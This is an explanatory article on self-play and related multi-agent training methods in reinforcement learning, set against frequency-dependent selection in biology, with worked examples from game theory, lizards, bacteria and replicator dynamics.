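# Self-play, league training and autocurricula compared with frequency-dependent selection

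## Background: payoffs, opponents and frequency-dependent selection

In self-play, an AI agent learns by playing games against its current version, or against its current and past versions. League training extends this to a population in which several kinds of agent train together, each against its own mixture of current and frozen opponents. When learners keep creating new tasks for one another by adapting, researchers call the resulting sequence an autocurriculum. In all of these methods, a strategy's score depends on which strategies it meets. Biologists have long studied the same dependence as frequency-dependent selection, in which the fitness of a type (roughly, the number of offspring its bearers leave) depends on how common it and the other types are.

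### Training with and without an opponent

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such frequency dependence. An agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated maze, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. It chooses its actions using a policy, which is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The objective J(θ) is the average reward over the randomness in the maze and in the policy's choices, and training adjusts θ to increase J. The agent's experience changes as it learns, because a better policy reaches parts of the maze that a worse one doesn't, but the function J stays the same. Parameters that score 0.7 on the first day of training would also score 0.7 on the last, so one can compare policies from any two moments of training, and progress means a higher J.

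A second agent, with parameters φ, now enters the maze to catch the first, whose score becomes J(θ, φ). If φ is fixed, the opponent is part of the environment, and training looks for a best response, the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. If the opponent also learns, training adjusts θ to raise J(θ, φ₁) at one step and J(θ, φ₂) at the next, which are different functions of θ. The same parameters θ may score 0.7 early in training and 0.2 later. Does such training still optimize one fixed target, and if so, what is it?

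### Rock-paper-scissors

The vocabulary for answering comes from game theory, and a children's game is enough to introduce it. A payoff matrix is a table of the average score each strategy gets against each other strategy. With 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the matrix for rock-paper-scissors, from the point of view of the player who picks the row, is:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
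|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The other player's scores are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so the game is zero-sum (one player's gain equals the other's loss).

Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns s − p on average. Paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. These three payoffs add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and that move beats the opponent on average. They are all zero only when r, p and s are each one third.

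Both players using that mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, possibly random mixtures, from which no player gains by deviating alone. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines a profile σ* as an equilibrium if uᵢ(σ*) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ, σ*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative σᵢ, where uᵢ is the player's payoff and the subscript −i stands for all other players. Rock-paper-scissors has no other equilibrium. If one player used any other mixture, the other could win on average, and the loser would gain by switching to one third each, which never loses on average.

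Equilibrium play is safe, but it does not exploit weak opponents. Against an opponent who always plays rock, paper scores 1 in every round, while the equilibrium mixture of one third each averages 0. Facing the equilibrium mixture also gives a learner no reason to adopt it, because every reply has the same expected score of zero.

Best response and equilibrium are therefore different goals, and *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) treats them as separate learning objectives. In the multi-step games it studies, the best response is the harder of the two to learn in the worst case, contrary to what one would guess. The paper gives near-optimal guarantees for learning an approximate equilibrium, but a computational hardness result for learning an approximate best response to a fixed opponent.

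Exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent can win against a policy. In a symmetric zero-sum game, it is zero at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who picks rock half the time and the other two a quarter each loses 0.25 a round to paper, so the exploitability is 0.25. Papers define the measure differently. For two players who both always play rock, the definition in *Quantifying Feature Importance* gives 1 to each player. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) adds up the best-response payoffs of all players, which gives 2. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages what each player could gain by deviating, which gives 1. Zero means the same thing under all three definitions in this game, but other values can be compared only after checking the scale.

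Exploitability is an obvious candidate for a fixed target because it gives a policy a single score that doesn't depend on which opponents are present. However, computing it exactly requires a best response, which is intractable in large games, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains. Computer poker researchers instead used a "local" best response, which gives only a lower bound. *Approximate exploitability* proposes training a new agent against the frozen policy and measuring how much it wins. This method can also miss weaknesses, since a better-trained attacker might win more, but the amount of training the attacker needs also indicates how hard the policy is to exploit.

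### From players to populations

This mathematics applies to animal populations even if no animal calculates a best response. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the game-theoretic treatment of animal behavior in 1973, with a paper on why animals often fight but rarely to the death. In their approach, an animal inherits its strategy, its payoff is its reproductive success, and the probabilities in a mixed strategy become shares of a population. If type j makes up a share xⱼ of the population, and Wᵢⱼ is the payoff to type i from meeting type j, then the fitness of type i is the sum of Wᵢⱼxⱼ over all types j, so it depends on how common each type is.

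The textbook example is the Hawk-Dove game, which UC Santa Cruz's *The Evolutionary Stable Strategy (ESS)* presents as an answer to the puzzle about lethal fights. Hawks always fight, while Doves back down when a contest escalates. Suppose winning the contested resource adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 4. Two Hawks average −1 each (half the time 2, half the time −4), a Hawk takes 2 from a Dove, who gets nothing, and two Doves average 1 each. Hawks average 1.7 and Doves 0.9 when one animal in ten is a Hawk, but Hawks average −0.7 and Doves 0.1 when nine in ten are. The two do equally well at half and half, and selection pushes the population toward that mix from either side.

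Under negative frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness falls as the type becomes more common. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, argue that it is central to maintaining diversity, because rare types can increase and abundant ones cannot drive the rest out. In a simulation in *Beyond two alleles*, three variants of a gene under this kind of selection each ended at one third of the population, whichever began at 70 percent, though finite populations fluctuated around that point by chance. Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, warns that misinterpretations are common, and the survival of several types side by side is not enough to establish this kind of selection.

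Under positive frequency-dependent selection, fitness rises as a type becomes more common. Warning colors work this way, since predators learn to avoid a pattern they meet often, and a poisonous animal with a novel pattern gets eaten. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* describes a related feedback that Ronald Fisher found in courtship, a runaway process in which female preferences and extravagant male traits reinforce each other.

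Rock-paper-scissors fits neither label neatly. Rock's payoff, s − p, does not include rock's own share. It depends on how the rest of the population divides between scissors, which rock beats, and paper, which beats rock. With such payoffs, the strategies' shares may cycle instead of settling.

### Sons and daughters

Fisher also supplied the classic case of negative frequency dependence, the sex ratio, in 1930. In a population of 20 females and 80 males that produces 160 young, each of the young has one mother and one father, so the females average 8 offspring and the males 2. A parent can therefore expect four times as many grandchildren from a daughter as from a son. Any inherited tendency to produce daughters spreads, so daughters become more common and their advantage shrinks until it disappears at equal numbers. The same argument favours sons when males are rarer. *Darwin, Fisher, and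 a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* (Osborne, 1996) shows that the essence of this argument was already in the 1871 edition of Darwin's *Descent of Man* and that Darwin cut it from the next edition.

*A demographic model for sex ratio evolution* explains the advantage of the rarer sex: the two sexes must contribute equally in total to later generations, so each member of the rarer sex contributes more on average. When the sexes are equally common, parents of sons and parents of daughters do equally well, much as every move scores the same against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each. Fisher's own version concerns parents' total investment in each sex rather than head counts, so the stable ratio need not be one to one if sons take more resources to raise than daughters.

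*Evolution of a balanced sex ratio by frequency-dependent selection in a fish* (1990) reports a direct test that supported the prediction, in five populations of a fish whose sex depends on temperature and whose response to temperature varies genetically. Constant temperatures at first skewed the sex ratio heavily, but over five to six years the rarer sex increased until the ratio was balanced. The argument is weaker for humans. Large studies find no heritable tendency to have sons or daughters, as Harper, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2026) note in *No Evidence of Genetic Basis to Variation in Human Offspring Sex Ratio*, and selection cannot act on a tendency that parents do not pass on.

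### Lizards with three throat colors

Hilbe (2025), in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*, takes his first example from a 1996 paper by Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively on the side-blotched lizard. Males of this species come in three types. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow-throated males resemble females, hold no territory and sneak matings in other males' territories. Orange males do well where blue is common, because they can take females from their blue neighbors. Yellow males do well where orange is common, because an orange male has too many females to watch. According to The New York Times (2026), he may have as many as six, compared with one or two for a blue male. Blue males do well where yellow is common, because guarding works against sneaking.

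Sinervo and Lively mapped which females lived on each male's range and estimated how each kind of neighbor changed a male's access to females. In 1992, for every orange neighbor, a blue male lost sole access to 0.11 females, while a yellow male gained sole access to 0.23 females and shared access equivalent to another 0.54. A blue male gained shared access equivalent to 0.25 females for every yellow neighbor. The largest estimate, a gain of 1.10 females for an orange male per blue neighbor in 1993, calls for caution because orange males had only 0.09 blue neighbors on average that year. The population completed one cycle, with blue peaking in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

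One turn through a cycle is weak evidence that a population keeps cycling. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) used counts of the main population from 1990 to 2013, plus counts from three populations that researchers had founded, each with a different color in excess. They fitted replicator dynamics, in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average, and estimated the whole 3 by 3 payoff matrix. The estimated payoffs still formed a loop of best responses, and the model reproduced oscillations of four to five years. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, each type did worst against its own kind. The lizards therefore combine a strategy cycle with ordinary negative frequency dependence, and the fitted model has a stable mixture of the three types at its center.

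Those estimates assumed three color variants of one gene, but *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) found only two. All 44 orange males in the sample had two copies of one variant, 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the other, and yellow males mostly shared the blue males' genetic makeup. Whether a male with that makeup turns blue or yellow seems to depend on whether he wins a territory. The rock-paper-scissors advantages still hold after this correction, and the game was more stable in simulations where inheritance did not fix every strategy. In simulated populations of 100 lizards, the old three-variant model lost a variant within 1,000 generations in 91 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent for a two-variant model in which 40 percent of the potential blues turned yellow.

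### Bacteria with and without a toxin

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* produce colicin, a toxin that kills other *E. coli*. A small fraction of the producers burst and release it, and the rest carry an immunity protein. Resistant strains survive because they have altered the membrane proteins through which colicin enters. Those proteins also take in nutrients, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones. They still outgrow the producers, whose toxin genes slow their growth further. The three types therefore form a cycle in which producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant cells, and resistant cells outgrow producers.

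In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues grew the three strains together, either in shaken flasks or on the surface of plates. Every 24 hours they copied the spatial pattern on each plate onto a fresh one. On the undisturbed plates, all three strains lasted the full week of the experiment, about 66 generations, in patches that moved across the surface as the strains displaced one another. In the flasks, the sensitive strain and the producers fell below detection, leaving only the resistant strain. The same happened on other plates where the researchers scrambled the pattern at every transfer, so the liquid did not cause the losses in the flasks.

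Producers do better when they are common. The review *Spatial structure* explains why they rarely thrive at low density in a well-mixed culture: a producer bears the whole burden of making its toxin but shares the benefit of the killing with every other survivor. On a still plate, the toxin stays near the cells that released it and their descendants take over the cleared ground, so producers need only be common locally. Pairwise growth tests gave similar results in the two settings. On a scale where 1 means equal growth, the resistant strain scored 1.91 against the producers in liquid and 1.90 on plates, and 0.59 and 0.73 against the sensitive strain. Both settings had the same competitive cycle among the strains but differed in which cells met.

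## How self-play makes the objective depend on the opponent

A runner in a maze has a single problem to solve if its chaser is fixed, but the problem keeps changing if the chaser also learns. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes such situations mathematically and separates games in which self-play increases one fixed function from games in which it can cycle.

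### A game as a function of two agents

Let W be the set of all agents that a given neural network can become, one for each setting of its weights. A functional-form game is a function φ that takes two agents v and w from this set and returns the score of v against w. (Here φ denotes the game, not the parameters of an opponent.) A positive score means that v beats w on average. The games here are zero-sum, so swapping the agents reverses the sign:

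φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

The score can be the probability that v wins minus one half, or the logarithm of the odds that v wins. If v wins three games in four, the first score is 0.25 and the second is log 3, about 1.10.

The rule about signs requires that either agent can take either side. Chess satisfies it if each pair plays two games, one with each color, and the maze does if every agent spends half its games running and half chasing. Balduzzi and colleagues leave aside contests between different kinds of agents, such as predators and prey, where using one agent's weights in the other's role would make no sense.

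Fixing the opponent w gives v an ordinary objective, φ_w(v) = φ(v, w), like J(θ) in single-agent training. The game has one such objective for every possible opponent. Training requires a procedure that takes v and one of these objectives and returns a new agent that scores higher by more than a small amount ε, if it can find one. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms can both do this.

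### The self-play loop

In its basic form, self-play repeats four steps:

1. Take the current agent v_t and freeze a copy of it as the opponent. This selects the objective φ_{v_t}.
2. Improve the agent against that copy until it finds a v_{t+1} with φ(v_{t+1}, v_t) > ε.
3. Replace the current agent with v_{t+1}.
4. Return to the first step, where the new agent becomes the opponent and the objective changes to φ_{v_{t+1}}.

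*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this version "vanilla" self-play to distinguish it from versions that also train the agent against its past policies.

The self-play loop has no built-in measure of progress. Because φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v), setting w = v gives φ(v, v) = 0, which means an agent is evenly matched with a copy of itself. Its win rate therefore starts each round at 50 percent, whether it plays like a beginner or a world champion. To find out whether training is working, a researcher has to test the agent against something else, such as a frozen opponent from outside the loop.

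Since φ(v, v) is zero for every v, its slope is also zero, and nobody could train an agent by maximizing it. Self-play instead holds the opponent w fixed and changes v in the direction that increases φ(v, w). Moving w in the same direction would produce an equal and opposite change. *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity* (Cebra and Strang, 2022) shows this by differentiating the sign rule, φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). The agent's score therefore rises in step 2 of the loop and returns to zero in step 3. Whether the gains accumulate depends on the game.

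### Games with a single rating

In a transitive game, one rating per agent settles who beats whom. Balduzzi and colleagues use the term in a strict sense, in which the score is exactly the difference between two ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

The opponent's rating f(w) is then a constant that the agent can't affect. Each objective φ_w is f shifted up or down by that constant, so every opponent gives the same best agent and the same direction of improvement.

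Self-play climbs that function because each step must satisfy φ(v_{t+1}, v_t) > ε, which here means that the rating rises by more than ε. The gains add up, so if an agent beats its predecessor by 0.2 and that predecessor beat its own by 0.3, the newest agent beats the oldest by 0.5. Each new opponent changes the objective only by a constant.

In such a game, self-play is unnecessary, because training against any one opponent, however weak, would find the same best agent. Which types are common in a population doesn't matter either, because the difference between two agents' average scores is f(v) − f(v′) against any mixture of opponents.

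Real win rates can't behave in quite this way, because no agent can win more than 100 percent of its games. The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess deals with this by passing the rating difference through an S-shaped curve:

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

The constant α sets the scale. By the usual convention in chess, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, which makes α about 0.0058. An agent that improves its rating slightly raises its win probability by an amount proportional to P(1 − P). This factor is largest in an even match and shrinks as the match becomes lopsided:

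| rating lead | win probability | benefit of a small improvement, relative to an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.73 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.33 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.04 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.004 |

The direction of improvement is still the one in which f rises fastest, whoever the opponent is, and only the strength of the signal varies. An agent that trains against a fixed weak opponent soon wins nearly every game, so getting better hardly changes its results. A fixed strong opponent causes the same problem at the start. The formula is symmetric, so a beginner that trails by 800 points also gains only 4 percent as much from a small improvement as it would against an equal opponent.

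This explains why self-play helps in games like chess and Go, where a rating predicts results well. The opponent starts each round with the agent's own rating, so training stays near the top row of the table. The changing opponent gives the agent a usable signal at each level of skill, while f, which the agent is climbing, does not change.

An Elo rating may misreport which of two agents would win, even when the agents have a consistent ranking. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) studies a family of three-player games in which player 1 beats both others and player 2 beats player 3. If player 1 wins 55 percent of games against each opponent and player 2 wins 95 percent against player 3, player 2 has the better overall record and receives the higher Elo rating, although it loses to player 1 more often than it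 wins. The ranking is still enough for self-play, because if each agent beats its predecessor and the game has no cycles, the newest agent beats all the earlier ones.

### Splitting a game into two parts

A cyclic game is the opposite extreme, in which every agent's average score over all possible opponents is zero, so its wins and losses cancel out, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every functional-form game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. They define the rating f(v) as the average score of v against all agents. These ratings average zero, because every win for one agent is an equal loss for another. The transitive part is the rating difference f(v) − f(w), and the remainder is the score φ(v, w) minus this difference. Averaged over all opponents w, both φ(v, w) and f(v) − f(w) equal f(v), so the remainder averages zero for every v and is therefore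 a cyclic game. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applies the theorem to human preferences between chatbot answers, adds that the split is unique once the weights of the agents in the average are fixed.

Take three agents, where A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.1. Counting the zero that each agent scores against itself, the average scores are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The scores then split as follows:

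| | score | rating difference | cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **B against C** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **C against A** | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The cyclic part is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.3. Self-play that starts from C moves to B, then to A, and then back to C, because C is the only agent that beats A. On that last move, C wins its match against A, but the rating falls from 0.1 to −0.1. Self-play therefore passes through the game's best-rated agent without stopping there.

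A cyclic part doesn't always produce a strategy cycle. If the ratings were twice as far apart, at 0.2, 0 and −0.2, A would beat C by 0.1 and self-play would stop at A. Cebra and Strang measure the size of each part by summing its squared scores, and the two sizes add up to the size of the whole game. The cyclic part makes up 82 percent of the first game and 53 percent of the second, even though the second has a consistent ranking.

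The ratings also depend on how common each agent is. Suppose C makes up half the population and A and B a quarter each. The average scores become 0.05 for A, 0.1 for B and −0.075 for C. B now has the highest rating, although no result between any two agents has changed. This is mathematically the same as frequency-dependent selection, because the theorem's rating is the fitness that a type would have in a population with those shares. In a strictly transitive game, changing the shares moves all the ratings by the same amount, so their order stays the same, but if the game has a cyclic part, changing the shares can change which agent ranks first.

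One should therefore be careful with statements that a game is, say, 80 percent transitive, because the figure depends on which agents the researcher included and on whether the scores are win probabilities or log odds. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), a study of cycles in real games, notes that there are also various ways to define the transitive and cyclic parts. Leaving agents out can hide a cycle altogether, as when someone who has only seen rock play paper concludes that paper is better.

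### Going round the disc

The simplest cyclic game with a continuous range of agents is the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, with two coordinates, and the score is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

The two coordinates stand for traits that trade off against each other. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (Strang, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) found such a trade-off between bluffing and calling in a simplified form of poker. The paper also rewrites the score in terms of angles, which makes it easier to picture. If both agents are on a circle of radius 1 around the center, v's score against w is the sine of the angle by which v is clockwise of w. This means v wins if that angle is less than half a turn, and its score is highest, at 1, when the angle is a quarter turn.

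Start self-play with any agent on this circle, and suppose that each round of training moves the agent 30 degrees clockwise. Every new agent beats its predecessor by the sine of 30 degrees, which is 0.5. Against the first agent, the results are different:

| steps of training | score against the previous agent | score against the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
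| 4 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 9 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 11 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0 |

After six steps the agent ties with the starting agent, and after seven it loses to it by 0.5. After twelve steps it is identical to the starting agent, even though it beat its previous version by 0.5 at every step. In a transitive game those twelve wins would add up to a lead of 6 over the starting agent, but here the lead is zero.

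After five steps, each of the six agents, counting the starting one, beats all those before it, so a researcher who stopped there would have a perfect ranking with the newest agent on top. Bertrand and colleagues prove more generally that the agents form a cycle if the center of the disc lies inside the smallest convex shape containing them all, and have a consistent ranking if it lies outside. The same game can therefore look entirely transitive or entirely cyclic depending on how far training has gone.

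A better training algorithm doesn't help, because the problem is in the objectives. An algorithm that found the best response every time would move a quarter turn per step and win each match by 1, but it would lose to the first agent after three steps and be back at the start after four. Every opponent w has an opposite on the circle, −w, and φ(v, −w) = −φ(v, w), so an agent's scores against the two cancel. Its average score over the whole circle is therefore zero wherever the agent is on it, and training can't raise that average.

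Self-play doesn't reduce exploitability either. In a disc of radius 1, every agent on the rim loses by 1 to the agent a quarter turn clockwise of it. The agent at the center scores zero against everyone, so it has zero exploitability and is the game's equilibrium, but self-play on the rim never moves toward it. If an agent starts between the center and the rim and takes plain gradient steps, each step is a straight line at right angles to its radius, so the agent drifts outward as it circles and becomes more exploitable.

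Strang and colleagues show that any table of scores between agents is a sum of disc games, and each agent can have a different position in each one. Huang and colleagues prove that a single disc game can't represent a cycle together with an agent that beats every member of it. The cycle surrounds the center of the disc, so some weighted mixture of its members ties with every agent, just as an agent at the center would. An agent that beat every member would also beat the mixture, so the disc can't contain one. This is one reason Huang and colleagues model preferences with a separate rating alongside the cyclic part.

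### Why each step looks like progress

Self-play only compares agents that are similar to each other, and among similar agents almost any smooth game is approximately transitive. Cebra and Strang derive this by expanding the score around an agent z. To a first approximation, the score of one neighbor of z against another is the difference between their local ratings. Cycles come only from a smaller second term, which combines a trait of one agent with a different trait of the other.

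On the disc, one can write both terms out. Let the two neighbors be z + a and z + b, where a and b are small steps. Then

φ(z + a, z + b) = φ(a, z) − φ(b, z) + φ(a, b)

The first two terms are the local ratings, and the last is the cyclic part. If z is on the rim and the steps have length 0.1, the ratings can be as large as 0.1, but the cyclic part is at most 0.01. So the agent can beat its neighbors by climbing its local rating. But each agent on the rim has a different local rating, which always increases in the clockwise direction. No single function on the disc can have all these slopes, because it would have to rise all the way around the rim and still return to its starting value.

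*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) gives the general condition under which small-step self-play climbs a fixed function. A matrix of second derivatives describes how the direction that self-play follows changes as the agent moves. The matrix has a symmetric part, which describes how the local rating curves, and a skew-symmetric part (flipping it across its diagonal reverses all the signs), which comes from the interaction between different traits. The condition is that the skew-symmetric part is zero everywhere, because a field of directions is the slope of a fixed function only if the whole matrix is symmetric. The skew-symmetric part is zero in a transitive game and makes up the whole matrix in the disc game.

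Even when self-play climbs a fixed function, it need not produce a strong agent. Suppose agents differ in a single trait x, and an agent whose trait is larger by d scores d − d³. A lead of 0.8 wins by about 0.29, but a lead of 1.6 loses by about 2.5. With only one trait, the skew part must be zero, and small-step self-play climbs x itself, raising it forever without returning to an earlier agent. Each agent beats the one just before it but loses badly to its distant ancestors.

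The same mathematics applies to populations. In their earlier paper, Cebra and Strang simulated evolving competitors and found that selection tended to make them more alike, and that competition among them became more transitive even when the starting population was almost perfectly cyclic. The exception is a population that gathers around a point where the local slope is zero. For example, three agents arranged in a triangle around the center of the disc play rock-paper-scissors no matter how small the triangle is.

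A consistent ranking among the last few versions of an agent is weak evidence that training has made it stronger overall, because similar agents would produce such a ranking in most smooth games. Matches against much older versions are more informative. In the disc game, they show by the seventh step that the agent has not become stronger overall. Those older versions can also serve as training opponents, and Balduzzi and colleagues develop this idea into algorithms that grow a population of agents instead of training a single one.

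## How learning updates resemble the equations of selection, and where they differ

Selection changes how common different types are in a population, and training changes the weights of a network, but under some simple learning rules the two follow the same equation. Gradient methods for training neural networks follow a slightly different equation, and the difference matters most when an opponent changes its strategy.

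### The replicator equation

The standard model of frequency-dependent selection is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, write it as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx]

Here xᵢ is the share of type i in the population and A is the payoff matrix. (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff of type i against a randomly chosen member of the population, and xᵀAx is the population's average payoff. A type's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. For example, a type with a 20 percent share and a payoff 0.3 above average gains share at a rate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per unit of time.

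The equation follows from assuming that each type multiplies at a rate equal to its payoff. The whole population then multiplies at the average payoff. A type's share is its size divided by the size of the population, so the share's growth rate is the type's payoff minus the average payoff. Adding the same constant to every payoff therefore does not affect how the shares change. A type whose share is zero stays at zero, even if its payoff would be high, because the equation describes reproduction without mutation.

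### Shares and probabilities

The shares of each type in a population are non-negative numbers that add up to one, and so are the probabilities with which a policy chooses its actions. The list (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) can describe a population in which half the members always play rock, or a single player who plays rock half the time. In *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024) point out that drawing a random individual from the population is equivalent to drawing an action from the policy. An action's average reward then corresponds to a type's fitness, and the policy's average reward to the population's mean fitness.

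The matching selection equations depend on whether the learner plays against itself or against another learner with its own policy. A learner in self-play has one list of probabilities, like a single population. Two separate learners correspond to two populations that meet only each other, each with its own replicator equation. In a Hawk-Dove game where a single population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, this mix is unstable with two populations. If one population has slightly more than half Hawks and the other slightly less, Hawk has the higher payoff in the first and Dove in the second, so the first ends up all Hawks and the second all Doves.

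### A learning rule that follows the equation

The economist John Cross studied a very simple form of reinforcement learning. The learner plays an action k, receives a reward u between 0 and 1, and moves its probabilities toward that action by an amount proportional to the reward. With a step size α, the update is:

- π(k) increases by αu(1 − π(k))
- every other π(a) decreases by αuπ(a)

The rule reinforces whatever action the learner just took, even if the reward was poor. An action becomes less likely over time only because the others receive more reinforcement when chosen.

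To find the average change in π(a), weight each case by how often it happens. The learner plays a with probability π(a), which contributes π(a) × αu(a)(1 − π(a)). It plays each other action b with probability π(b), which contributes −π(b) × αu(b)π(a). The sum is

α π(a)[u(a) − ū]

where ū is the average reward under the current policy. This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. For example, suppose a learner chooses between two actions with equal probability, one paying 0.8 and the other 0.4, and α is 0.1. Playing the better action raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.54, and playing the worse one lowers it to 0.48. The average change is a gain of 0.01, and the formula gives the same number: 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6).

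Individual updates are still random. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit. As the step size shrinks, the learner needs more updates to move the same distance, and their randomness averages out. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the result for Cross's rule, with convergence holding only over any fixed, finite stretch of time. A learner with a small but constant step size can still drift far from the predicted path if it runs long enough.

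Imitation leads to the same equation. Soma and colleagues analyze a model in which each individual picks a random member of the population and copies its type with a probability equal to that member's payoff. No individual learns by trial and error, but in a very large population each type's share changes in the same way that an action's probability changes on average under Cross's rule.

### The extra factor in policy gradients

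Modern systems rarely adjust probabilities directly. A typical network outputs a number y(a) for each action, known as a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = e^(y(a)) / Σ_b e^(y(b))

Policy-gradient methods move the parameters in the direction that increases the average reward, J = Σ_b π(b)u(b). In the simplest case, the logits themselves are the parameters. Raising y(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and decreases every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). The slope of J is therefore

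∂J/∂y(a) = π(a)(1 − π(a))u(a) − Σ_{b≠a} π(a)π(b)u(b) = π(a)[u(a) − ū]

This looks like the replicator equation again, as Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) note in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*. But the replicator equation gives the change in a probability, and this formula gives the change in a logit. To compare them, one has to write both for the same quantity. A softmax policy depends only on the differences between logits, and the replicator equation changes those differences as if each logit moved at the rate u(a) − ū. So the two rules are:

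- replicator equation: dy(a)/dt = u(a) − ū
- softmax policy gradient: dy(a)/dt = π(a)[u(a) − ū]

The policy gradient has an extra factor of π(a), so it learns slowly about actions that it rarely takes. Suppose one action pays 1, its only alternative pays 0, and the better action starts with a low probability. The time it needs to reach a probability of one half is:

| starting probability | replicator equation | softmax policy gradient |
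|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |

A larger step size would shorten all the times in the last column by the same factor, but each tenfold drop in the starting probability would still make the wait almost ten times longer. This slow recovery may do little harm against a fixed opponent, since an action that has become rare is usually a bad one, but when the opponent is also learning, an action can be bad for a long time and then become the best reply.

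Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, demonstrated the problem in matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, or how much less the learner earned than the best single action would have earned over the whole game. The policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a useless third action that always forfeits the round, its regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds, even with the best step size for each game length. An older algorithm called Hedge, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its total past payoff, had nearly constant regret in both versions.

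### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes and colleagues remove the extra factor by changing one line of the policy-gradient algorithm. For a network with parameters θ, let q(a) be the estimated payoff of action a, v the average payoff under the current policy, and η the step size. The two updates are:

- policy gradient: θ ← θ + η Σ_a ∇π(a; θ)[q(a) − v]
- Neural Replicator Dynamics: θ ← θ + η Σ_a ∇y(a; θ)[q(a) − v]

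The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the parameters. The new method uses the slope of the logits instead of the probabilities used in the usual method, so it skips the softmax, where the factor π(a) arises. If every action has its own logit and there is only one decision to make, each logit changes by η[q(a) − v]. Hennes and colleagues show that this is the same algorithm as Hedge and a discrete-time form of the replicator equation.

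Neural Replicator Dynamics was tested against the policy gradient in three small games with hidden information: two simplified forms of poker, and Goofspiel, in which players bid for point cards. With neural-network policies and reward functions that changed sign during training, it approached equilibrium faster than the policy gradient in all three games and ended closer to equilibrium. Both methods also used a regularization term, so the results do not show that removing the action-probability factor from the update alone makes a network's current policy converge.

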